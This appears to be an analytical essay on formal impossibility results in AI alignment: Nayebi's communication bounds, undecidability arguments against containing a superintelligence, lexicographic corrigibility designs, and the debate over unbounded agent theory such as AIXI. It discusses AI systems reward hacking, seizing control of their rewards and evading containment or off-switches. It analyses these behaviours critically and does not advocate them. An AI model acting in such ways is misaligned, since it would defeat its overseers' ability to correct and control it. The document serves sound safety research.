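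The growth with N² is also less well supported than the growth with M. In the original version of the proof, Nayebi (2025) gives each agent a random integer, asks the agents to agree on the sum, and adds up a lower bound for every pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but nine of them could send their integers to the tenth, which could send the total back to each, for 18 messages in all. This example seems to support growth in proportion to N, not N². Nayebi considers the number of objectives the more fundamental obstacle, because people mostly need AI systems to agree with people, not with each other.

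The theorem is also a worst-case result. It proves that agreement requires this much communication for some objectives and priors, and random integers are a natural choice because knowing one gives no information about another. Typical human values are probably more closely related. Someone who objects to the theft of cars will almost certainly object to the theft of bicycles, so an AI system can learn both from one answer. If 1,000 objectives depended on only 20 underlying judgements, the agents might need to discuss only those 20. A worst-case bound still matters to a developer who wants a guarantee for any set of values, but it doesn't predict how much communication people's actual values would require.

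Agreement in Nayebi's sense may be more than a developer needs. Suppose a person scores two plans at 0.6 and 0.4, and an AI system scores them at 0.9 and 0.2. They disagree by more than 0.1 about each plan but would both choose the first. Nayebi notes that his framework can cover this case by making the choice of action the objective. But a system can be safe without agreeing, if it carries out its operator's decision even though it expects a different plan to do better.

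That possibility also affects the third condition, because perfect rationality restricts an agent as well as helping it. An ideal Bayesian has to believe what its evidence supports, whereas developers can build a system that acts on its operator's estimate. The restriction in the table's second row is more serious. It excludes a plain truthful answer to a yes-or-no question, because "yes" would be certain in one state and impossible in another. Real agents do give plain answers, so the bound containing D doesn't automatically apply to them, although Nayebi considers the restriction mild because agents usually change their beliefs gradually.

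### When computation is limited

Nayebi gives an example for limited agents in which two agents share a prior and have one objective, with ε and δ both at 1/2. To make their conversation hard to distinguish from one between ideal Bayesians, his method may need a number of calculations that has about 19 trillion digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. But this is an upper bound on one method, so it doesn't rule out doing the task with far fewer calculations.

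The lower bound for limited agents comes from rare events. If two priors differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, an agent that learns by sampling needs about a billion samples to encounter it. In Nayebi's worst case, this probability shrinks exponentially with the number of states. Someone who already knew about the event could mention it, but the bound doesn't cover that method. Such a small difference between priors changes the expected value of a score between 0 and 1 by at most about one in a billion, so it matters only if the objective singles out the rare event, as an objective about catastrophes would.

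Nayebi infers from these bounds that reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting errors in its reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The bounds support a weaker claim, that testing a limited sample of states will miss some rare ones. Whether a trained system finds and exploits those states depends on its training. His advice to concentrate tests on the states where errors would be most dangerous is sensible either way.

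### Programs that no procedure can check

Computability theory gives a different kind of impossibility result, about questions that no procedure can always answer, however long it runs. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure answers this correctly for every program and input.

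Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine. A journal published a version of their paper in 2021. They imagine a checker that decides, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Now take any program T and write a new one that does two things:

1. run T on its input in isolation;
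2. if T stops, harm people.

The new program is harmful exactly when T stops. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. For example, T could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the new program would ever do harm.

Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about behaviour. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property that depends only on what the program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example from Alfonseca and colleagues is whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is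 easy to count.

The standard reply is to restrict the programs. Suppose a program must stop within 1,000 steps. Running it in a simulator for that long shows whether it issues a forbidden command on a given input. If it reads at most one bit per step, only its first 1,000 input bits can matter, which leaves about 10³⁰¹ cases. Whether it issues a forbidden command on at least one input is therefore decidable, although nobody could try every case in practice.

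Nayebi's bound idealises the agents that have to do the job, which makes their failure more informative. Alfonseca and colleagues also idealise the thing to be checked, by assuming the superintelligent machine can simulate any program. Real computers have finite memory, and a developer can limit how long a system runs. These limits make the checker's task easier than the one in the theorem, so the impossibility doesn't carry over to real systems.

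Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty needs a powerful programming language and the state of the world as its input. This is a good objection to checking everything in advance, but a useful system can still have a time limit, and a language model with a cap on its output always stops. The harder problem is that the simulator shows only which command the program issues, while the harm done by a command such as deleting a file depends on what was in the file.

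The theorem uses a strict standard for containment, which requires blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. A checker that blocks everything is safe, and one that allows only programs with a proof of harmlessness is safe if the proofs and their assumptions are correct. The theorem implies that a safe checker must sometimes block a harmless program, which may be acceptable.

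Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very small programs that run for as long as possible before stopping. At the time, nobody knew whether the best known five-state machine, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, held the record. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it did. No method works for machines of every size, but the collaboration settled this case by analysing a finite set of machines.

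### Impossibility claims of 2025 and 2026

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites newer results that imposing a time limit doesn't avoid. According to Großmann, Agarwal proved in 2026 that deciding whether a feed-forward neural network meets a given alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every such network. These networks are finite and always stop. In 2025, Yao found a similar difficulty in checking policies against strict safety requirements. Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

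All these results are about the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges for the results on verification. He argues that the worst case is the right one to study when someone claims a general guarantee, which seems correct. But his title overstates what the theorems prove. A developer needs only one useful network with a reliable safety argument, not a procedure that can certify every possible network, and can choose an architecture that makes the argument easier. Rice's theorem applies only if some programs have the property, so the undecidability of safety can't show that there are no safe programs.

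Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. He replies that rare failures add up over many uses and can spread from one system to others. This reply is strongest for systems that can cause irreversible harm. He also discusses Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to verify systems against a specification and a model of the world. He objects that its guarantees are only as good as that model, which is a serious practical problem but not a mathematical impossibility.

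### Assumptions a designer can change

An impossibility result is most useful when it depends on something developers control. The Curiosity theorem, for instance, gives them a reason to stop requiring asymptotic optimality, and Nayebi's first bound gives them a reason to choose fewer objectives. Nayebi proposes starting with corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown.

In his post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi reports a proof that no single unrestricted reward function can secure everything corrigibility requires. He therefore gives his agent five objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, preserving the off-switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. No amount of success at the task can compensate for disabling the switch. He proves that an optimal agent with these priorities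 is corrigible in his model.

A commenter objected that such an agent would in practice consider only its first priority. If one action had a 99.9999% chance of satisfying that priority and another had a 99.9998% chance, the agent would take the action with the higher chance, however badly it did on everything else. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives are tests of a single step and don't depend on long-range forecasts. Waiting, for example, always satisfies the first objective. The commenter accepted this but said the challenge was to get an actual AI system to be so short-sighted.

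Nayebi's proposal for achieving corrigibility is a possibility result, so it doesn't transfer to trained systems merely because they are weaker than the agents in the proof. He proves that the probability of failure grows only linearly with errors in planning and learning. But someone still has to measure those errors in a trained system, and he says it is an open empirical question how well the approach would scale to current language models.

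## Should theory start from unlimited agents?

Nayebi began with agents that have unlimited computing power, then turned to limited ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI, long recommended a similar order for designing safe systems. Researchers would first work out how to solve a problem on an impossibly large computer, and only then on a real one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, defends this method in *Unbounded analysis*.

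### The argument from chess

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that someone must be hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He was right, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. Each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move has to follow from another, and Poe thought the opponent's free choices would disrupt any fixed arrangement of gears.

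Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess described how a program could play perfectly by searching every possible game. The program works backwards from the positions where the game is over. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise it is drawn. The program has a reply to every possible move, so it doesn't need to predict the opponent's choice, which answers Poe's objection.

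Nobody could run this program, since there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of ordinary length. Programmers needed another 47 years and several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. One was alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply refutes it. With 35 legal moves per position, looking ahead eight moves (four by each player) means checking about 2.3 trillion final positions. If the program tries the best moves first, pruning reduces this to about 3 million without changing the answer.

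Yudkowsky's premise is that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less. He argues that such a person is still confused about what the work consists of. Edgar Allan Poe, for example, could not have written a practical chess program because he didn't have the concept of a search tree, let alone a way to prune one.

*MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) applies this test to AI safety. Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method would not work because its hypotheses are programs that only predict percepts. AIXI can read the reward from a predicted percept, but it has no way to find and count the carbon atoms inside a hypothesis. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program the diamond-maker even by brute force, so more computing power would not help.

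Yudkowsky adds that a fully specified agent makes arguments easier to settle. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own rewards, nobody could reply that the definition had meant something else. He also expects stronger systems to have fewer quirks. Early chess programs made odd moves that reflected their particular algorithms, but modern ones mostly make good moves.

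Another of his reasons was that the AI programs of the time were too simple to show many of the problems that advanced systems would have. A later comment on *Unbounded analysis* points out that this referred to the algorithms of a decade ago. His reason is weaker now because researchers can produce exploration hacking in language models and study it directly.

### Three ways to go wrong on paper

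Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can run an unbounded program, so some errors are harder to catch. He imagines a theory in which a chess program should choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness". A programmer trying to implement this would get stuck on the function that calculates goodness, but a theorist who never wrote code could give goodness a Greek letter and not notice that it had no definition.

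His remedy is to write the method as a program that a large enough computer could run. This catches missing definitions, but not false assumptions. For example, AIXI is completely defined, but an agent that plans with it can still pull out its own memory chips.

A theorist can also simplify away the hard part of a problem, and Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign of this. MIRI spent years on what it calls tiling agents, which want to build successors that share their goals. With unlimited computing power, an agent could simulate a proposed successor exactly and check everything it would do. But an agent can't contain an exact simulation of something as large as itself, so every successor would have to be smaller than its maker. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that the agent be able to trust a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

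A theory can also leave the hard part of a problem in an undefined term. AIXI's formula valued the trade of the memory chips at 12, while the true value was 3.9. A theorist could add a term R to cover every effect of damage to the agent, and the formula would be right if R = −8.1. But calculating R requires working out what the robot will do without its chips, which was the original problem.

### Who gets the extra computing power?

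Yudkowsky's premise is trivially true of any single problem, because a program that works on an ordinary computer also works on a larger one. When the commenter Jacob Cannell suggested that extra computing power might make a problem harder, Soares replied that one can always "just… not use it".

For the same reason, the premise doesn't determine what to work on first. Anyone who finds a practical solution has also found an unbounded one. Looking for the unbounded solution first may still be a good order of work, but that depends on how research goes in practice. Chess gives some support for this order, since alpha-beta pruning speeds up Shannon's search. But a practical solution need not be a faster version of the unbounded one. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to play blitz chess at grandmaster strength without searching ahead, although it learned from the evaluations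 of a program that does search.

Soares's reply also assumes that whoever is solving the problem has the computing power. In safety theory, the system that needs to be made safe often has it instead, which changes the problem. Suppose one plan in a billion exploits a flaw in an agent's reward. An agent that examines every plan will find it. An agent that examines 1,000 plans at random has a one in a million chance of finding it in any one decision. The limited agent could be safe enough for a few hundred decisions with a reward that would be disastrous in the unlimited one. So a designer's failure to find a flawless reward for the unlimited agent doesn't show that the limited agent can't be made safe.

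Kaj Sotala, another commenter, argued that assuming unlimited computing power can direct attention to the wrong questions. An agent like AIXI can derive everything from one true model of the world. A theorist who starts from such an agent will worry about what a diamond-maker does when it discovers that its true model contains quantum fields and no carbon atoms. A limited system never has a single true model. It might model things as atoms for chemistry and as solid shapes for stacking boxes, and switch between the two. The theorist then has to ask how the system can keep track of the same carbon atoms in every model.

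Sotala expected AI researchers to solve this problem anyway, because no general AI could work without a solution. That seems too optimistic about safety. A system might translate between its models well enough to do its tasks but still lose part of its goal in the process.

Limits can also create problems that an unlimited agent never has, such as the obfuscated arguments Barnes and Christiano found when people played debate.

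### Momentum or fitness?

The method is more promising if capable systems have a lot in common whatever their design. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, credits Richard Ngo with introducing the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. Ngo used it for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, whatever the object is made of. A few basic traits aren't enough to calculate an animal's fitness, which depends on nearly everything about the animal and its surroundings, so thick fur helps in the Arctic but not in a desert.

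Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since human minds and neural networks are both messy. If he is right, theorems about unlimited intelligence may apply very little to the systems people build. He made the same objection to Turner's use of optimal policies.

A critic of MIRI drew a similar lesson from AIXI, arguing that the uncomputable theory of an intelligent agent is very simple, so all the difficulty of building one must lie in the practicalities the theory ignores. A researcher working with MIRI replied that it would be wonderful if the theory of a *safe* unlimited agent were as simple. This is a good reply, because AIXI's formula specifies how to maximise a reward but not which reward is safe to maximise.

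The same researcher proposed first designing a safe agent around Solomonoff's predictor, then asking whether a practical predictor such as a neural network could replace it. The design would have to tolerate the replacement's errors. Good average accuracy would not be enough, because Li and Teng showed that a predictor can be nearly perfect on average and useless in a rare environment.

The criticism that such theory doesn't fit learned systems has become more serious with the success of deep learning. An anonymous commenter on an essay by Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, objects that researchers developed these frameworks well before language models and present them as independent of architecture and training data. The commenter also quotes Soares's prediction that the first minds humanity makes will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If Soares is right,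 theorems about agents with a tidy utility function may not fit the first dangerous systems, even if they fit later ones.

In a 2025 comment on the same essay, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to rationality realism. He would like researchers to treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. The comment doesn't include an argument for the change, so it is a reason to reread his old objections but not yet a reason to drop them.

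### What defenders want from a theorem

Rice and Manheim (2022) call MIRI's work on highly reliable agent designs one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety, and set out four central arguments about it to reduce confusion. Some of that confusion arises because defenders of idealised theory want different things from it.

Bensinger says in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studied decision theory because puzzles about counterfactuals (what would happen if an agent acted differently) and coordination reveal gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, not because it wanted AI systems to follow a decision theory. On this view, the agent that misses out on five dollars because of a proof it finds is worth studying even if no real system chooses by searching for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant likewise say that they mostly don't try to connect their problems to specific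 failures of AI systems.

This defence makes the work hard to test, because it leaves no predictions to check. One could still ask whether people who know the theory design or inspect real systems better. Soares offers probability theory as a precedent. Engineers don't build perfect Bayesian reasoners, but the theory lets them notice that a system which gives a hypothesis a prior of zero can never learn that the hypothesis is true.

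Another possible motive, which gsastry mentions in the discussion of Bensinger's comment, is that an ideal reasoner resembles a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine whose efficiency no real engine can exceed. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, its efficiency is 1 − 300/600 = 50%, so an engineer whose engine reaches 35% knows that at most 15 percentage points remain. A theory of agents could provide a similar limit for prediction, since no predictor can have a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. It is much less clear how this could work for safety, because a system that falls short of a perfect reward maximiser could be harmless, or dangerous in a different way.

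Other defenders point out that mathematicians use infinite limits all the time. Machine-learning researchers routinely cite the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects infinities on principle, but a valid limit theorem can still have little practical use. This one doesn't specify how large the network must be or whether training will find the right parameters, so nobody can use it to choose a design.

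One critic warned that a theorem's assumptions can fail in the real world in ways mathematicians overlook. The critic told a story about a team that uses differential equations to prove that its training process will produce a safe system. The equations describe continuous training, but real training moves in steps and reaches a different result. A defender replied that if a theorem's assumptions don't fit reality, the theorist chose the wrong ones. The defender would start with weak assumptions that clearly hold, test the results, and gradually add stronger assumptions.

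Minimising x² shows how moving in steps can change the outcome. If x moves continuously downhill, it always approaches 0. The slope is 2x, so if x instead moves downhill in steps of 1.1 times the slope, each step replaces x with −1.2x. Starting from 1, x is about 38 after twenty steps. A theorist can easily add a condition on the step size, but has to realise first that step size matters.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme tries not to rely on limits alone. It seeks regret bounds that hold after a finite amount of data, and agents with realistic computing power. Such bounds would supply the rates and constants that a limit omits, though someone would still have to check that the bounds are small enough to be useful.

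Wyeth accepts that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all. He hopes to transfer only guarantees that hold regardless of constant factors. For example, a change of universal machine can cut a hypothesis's starting weight by a factor of a thousand. The agent will still learn to predict well. But if two hypotheses about what people want fit all the evidence so far, that factor could determine which one the agent acts on.

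Wyeth therefore thinks that the theory of AIXI is more useful for control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm whatever values it has, than for giving it exactly the right ones. This is a sensible way to choose among theorems, but constants can matter for control too. For instance, BoMAI's operators have to work with it before it reaches its limit.

### Two track records outside AI safety

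Both sides appeal to history. Soares cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before electronic computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on firm foundations. Critics reply that Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer a century before Turing, and that gamblers managed without probability theory for thousands of years. The anonymous commenter on Altair's essay adds that people remember only the mathematics that turned out to be useful, to which another commenter answers that most experiments are forgotten too.

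We can learn more about whether theory should start from unlimited agents by looking at fields where people could measure whether advice based on asymptotic theory was good. Lists of famous successes can't settle the question.

In the analysis of algorithms, the limit has usually been a useful guide to practice. To sort n items, insertion sort needs about n²/4 comparisons on average, while merge sort needs about n·log₂ n. For 20 items, that is 100 comparisons against 86. For a million items, it is 250 billion against 20 million, a ratio of more than 12,000, which no plausible difference in constants could offset. The limit correctly predicts that merge sort is faster for large lists, and programmers can time both methods to find out how long a list must be before this holds. Many sorting programs use insertion sort for short stretches and another method for the rest.

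Even here, the limit sometimes misleads. The simplex method solves planning problems such as dividing a factory's time among products. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which a standard version of the method takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 50. The method usually needs far fewer steps on practical problems, so people kept using it. The anonymous commenter raises the opposite case, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time but has constants so large that nobody can use it.

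Classical learning theory gave worse advice about neural networks. It limits the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data to something of the order of

√(d/n).

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the largest number of examples that models of that kind can fit under any labelling. If d stays fixed while n grows, the gap goes to zero. This suggests keeping d well below n, which seems to rule out very large networks.

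In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on 50,000 pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the labels perfectly, which suggests that d was at least comparable to n. In that case, the bound permits an error of 100% on new pictures. Yet one of these networks, trained on the correct labels, classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. Developers later built much larger networks, which often did better still.

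The bound was true, but it also has to hold for random labels, where the same network did no better than guessing on new pictures. It covers every model that fits the data, so it leaves out how training arrives at particular ones. The reassuring limit also keeps the size of the network fixed as the data grows, whereas developers increased both together. A bound that describes the wrong sequence of systems can therefore mislead people as badly as a limit, even if it holds for every n.

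Theorists have since improved on the classical bound by taking account of the network that training produces. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved an upper bound of about 16% on the error of a randomised network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Its measured error was about 3%. The classical bound would have been useless here because the network had far more parameters than training examples.

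In both fields, people could build the systems and see where the theory was wrong. Safety theorists can do this for assumptions they can test on today's systems, such as stability in debate, but not for a theorem about how a much more capable system behaves. Waiting to test the theorem until that system exists could be dangerous.

### What agent foundations has produced so far

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that tries to work out mathematically what an agent is. Altair, who works in the field, wrote in August 2025 that he found it hard to think of experiments relevant to his work because powerful agents don't exist yet and existing models don't display what he is trying to understand. Commenters objected that people and language models are both at least partly agents, so a theory of agency should apply to them.

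Altair replied that he does want his theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but has none ready to test. He had been working on it for a little over three years and expected it might take a few more. Nate Showell, a commenter, considered the field's "persistent failure" to connect idealised models with real systems a reason to doubt that the models are relevant.

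Wyeth offered a counterexample in the same discussion, though it concerned prediction rather than safety. He had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting Solomonoff's distribution from examples in their prompt, without extra training, and an experiment apparently confirmed this. He called the connection very loose, and Zenil and colleagues have since found that most of the models they tested fell steadily further behind a simple code.

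Unbounded theory has had some influence on AI development. According to Soares, the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four signs that it was time to work on general AI. This influenced when people started, but influencing the start date is different from making the resulting systems safe.

In 2026, Wyeth wrote that safety research based on AIXI was making theoretical progress that suggested real implementations, and that he hoped to build some soon. Yudkowsky and Soares have become much more pessimistic. According to a footnote quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. Their pessimism also covers experimental work, so it is not specifically evidence against starting from unlimited agents.

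Altair finds encouragement in nuclear physics, where researchers got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try. But they did not rely on theory alone. Before Enrico Fermi's group started the first reactor in 1942, it built a series of smaller uranium and graphite piles that could not sustain a reaction, and used measurements from them to work out how large the reactor needed to be.
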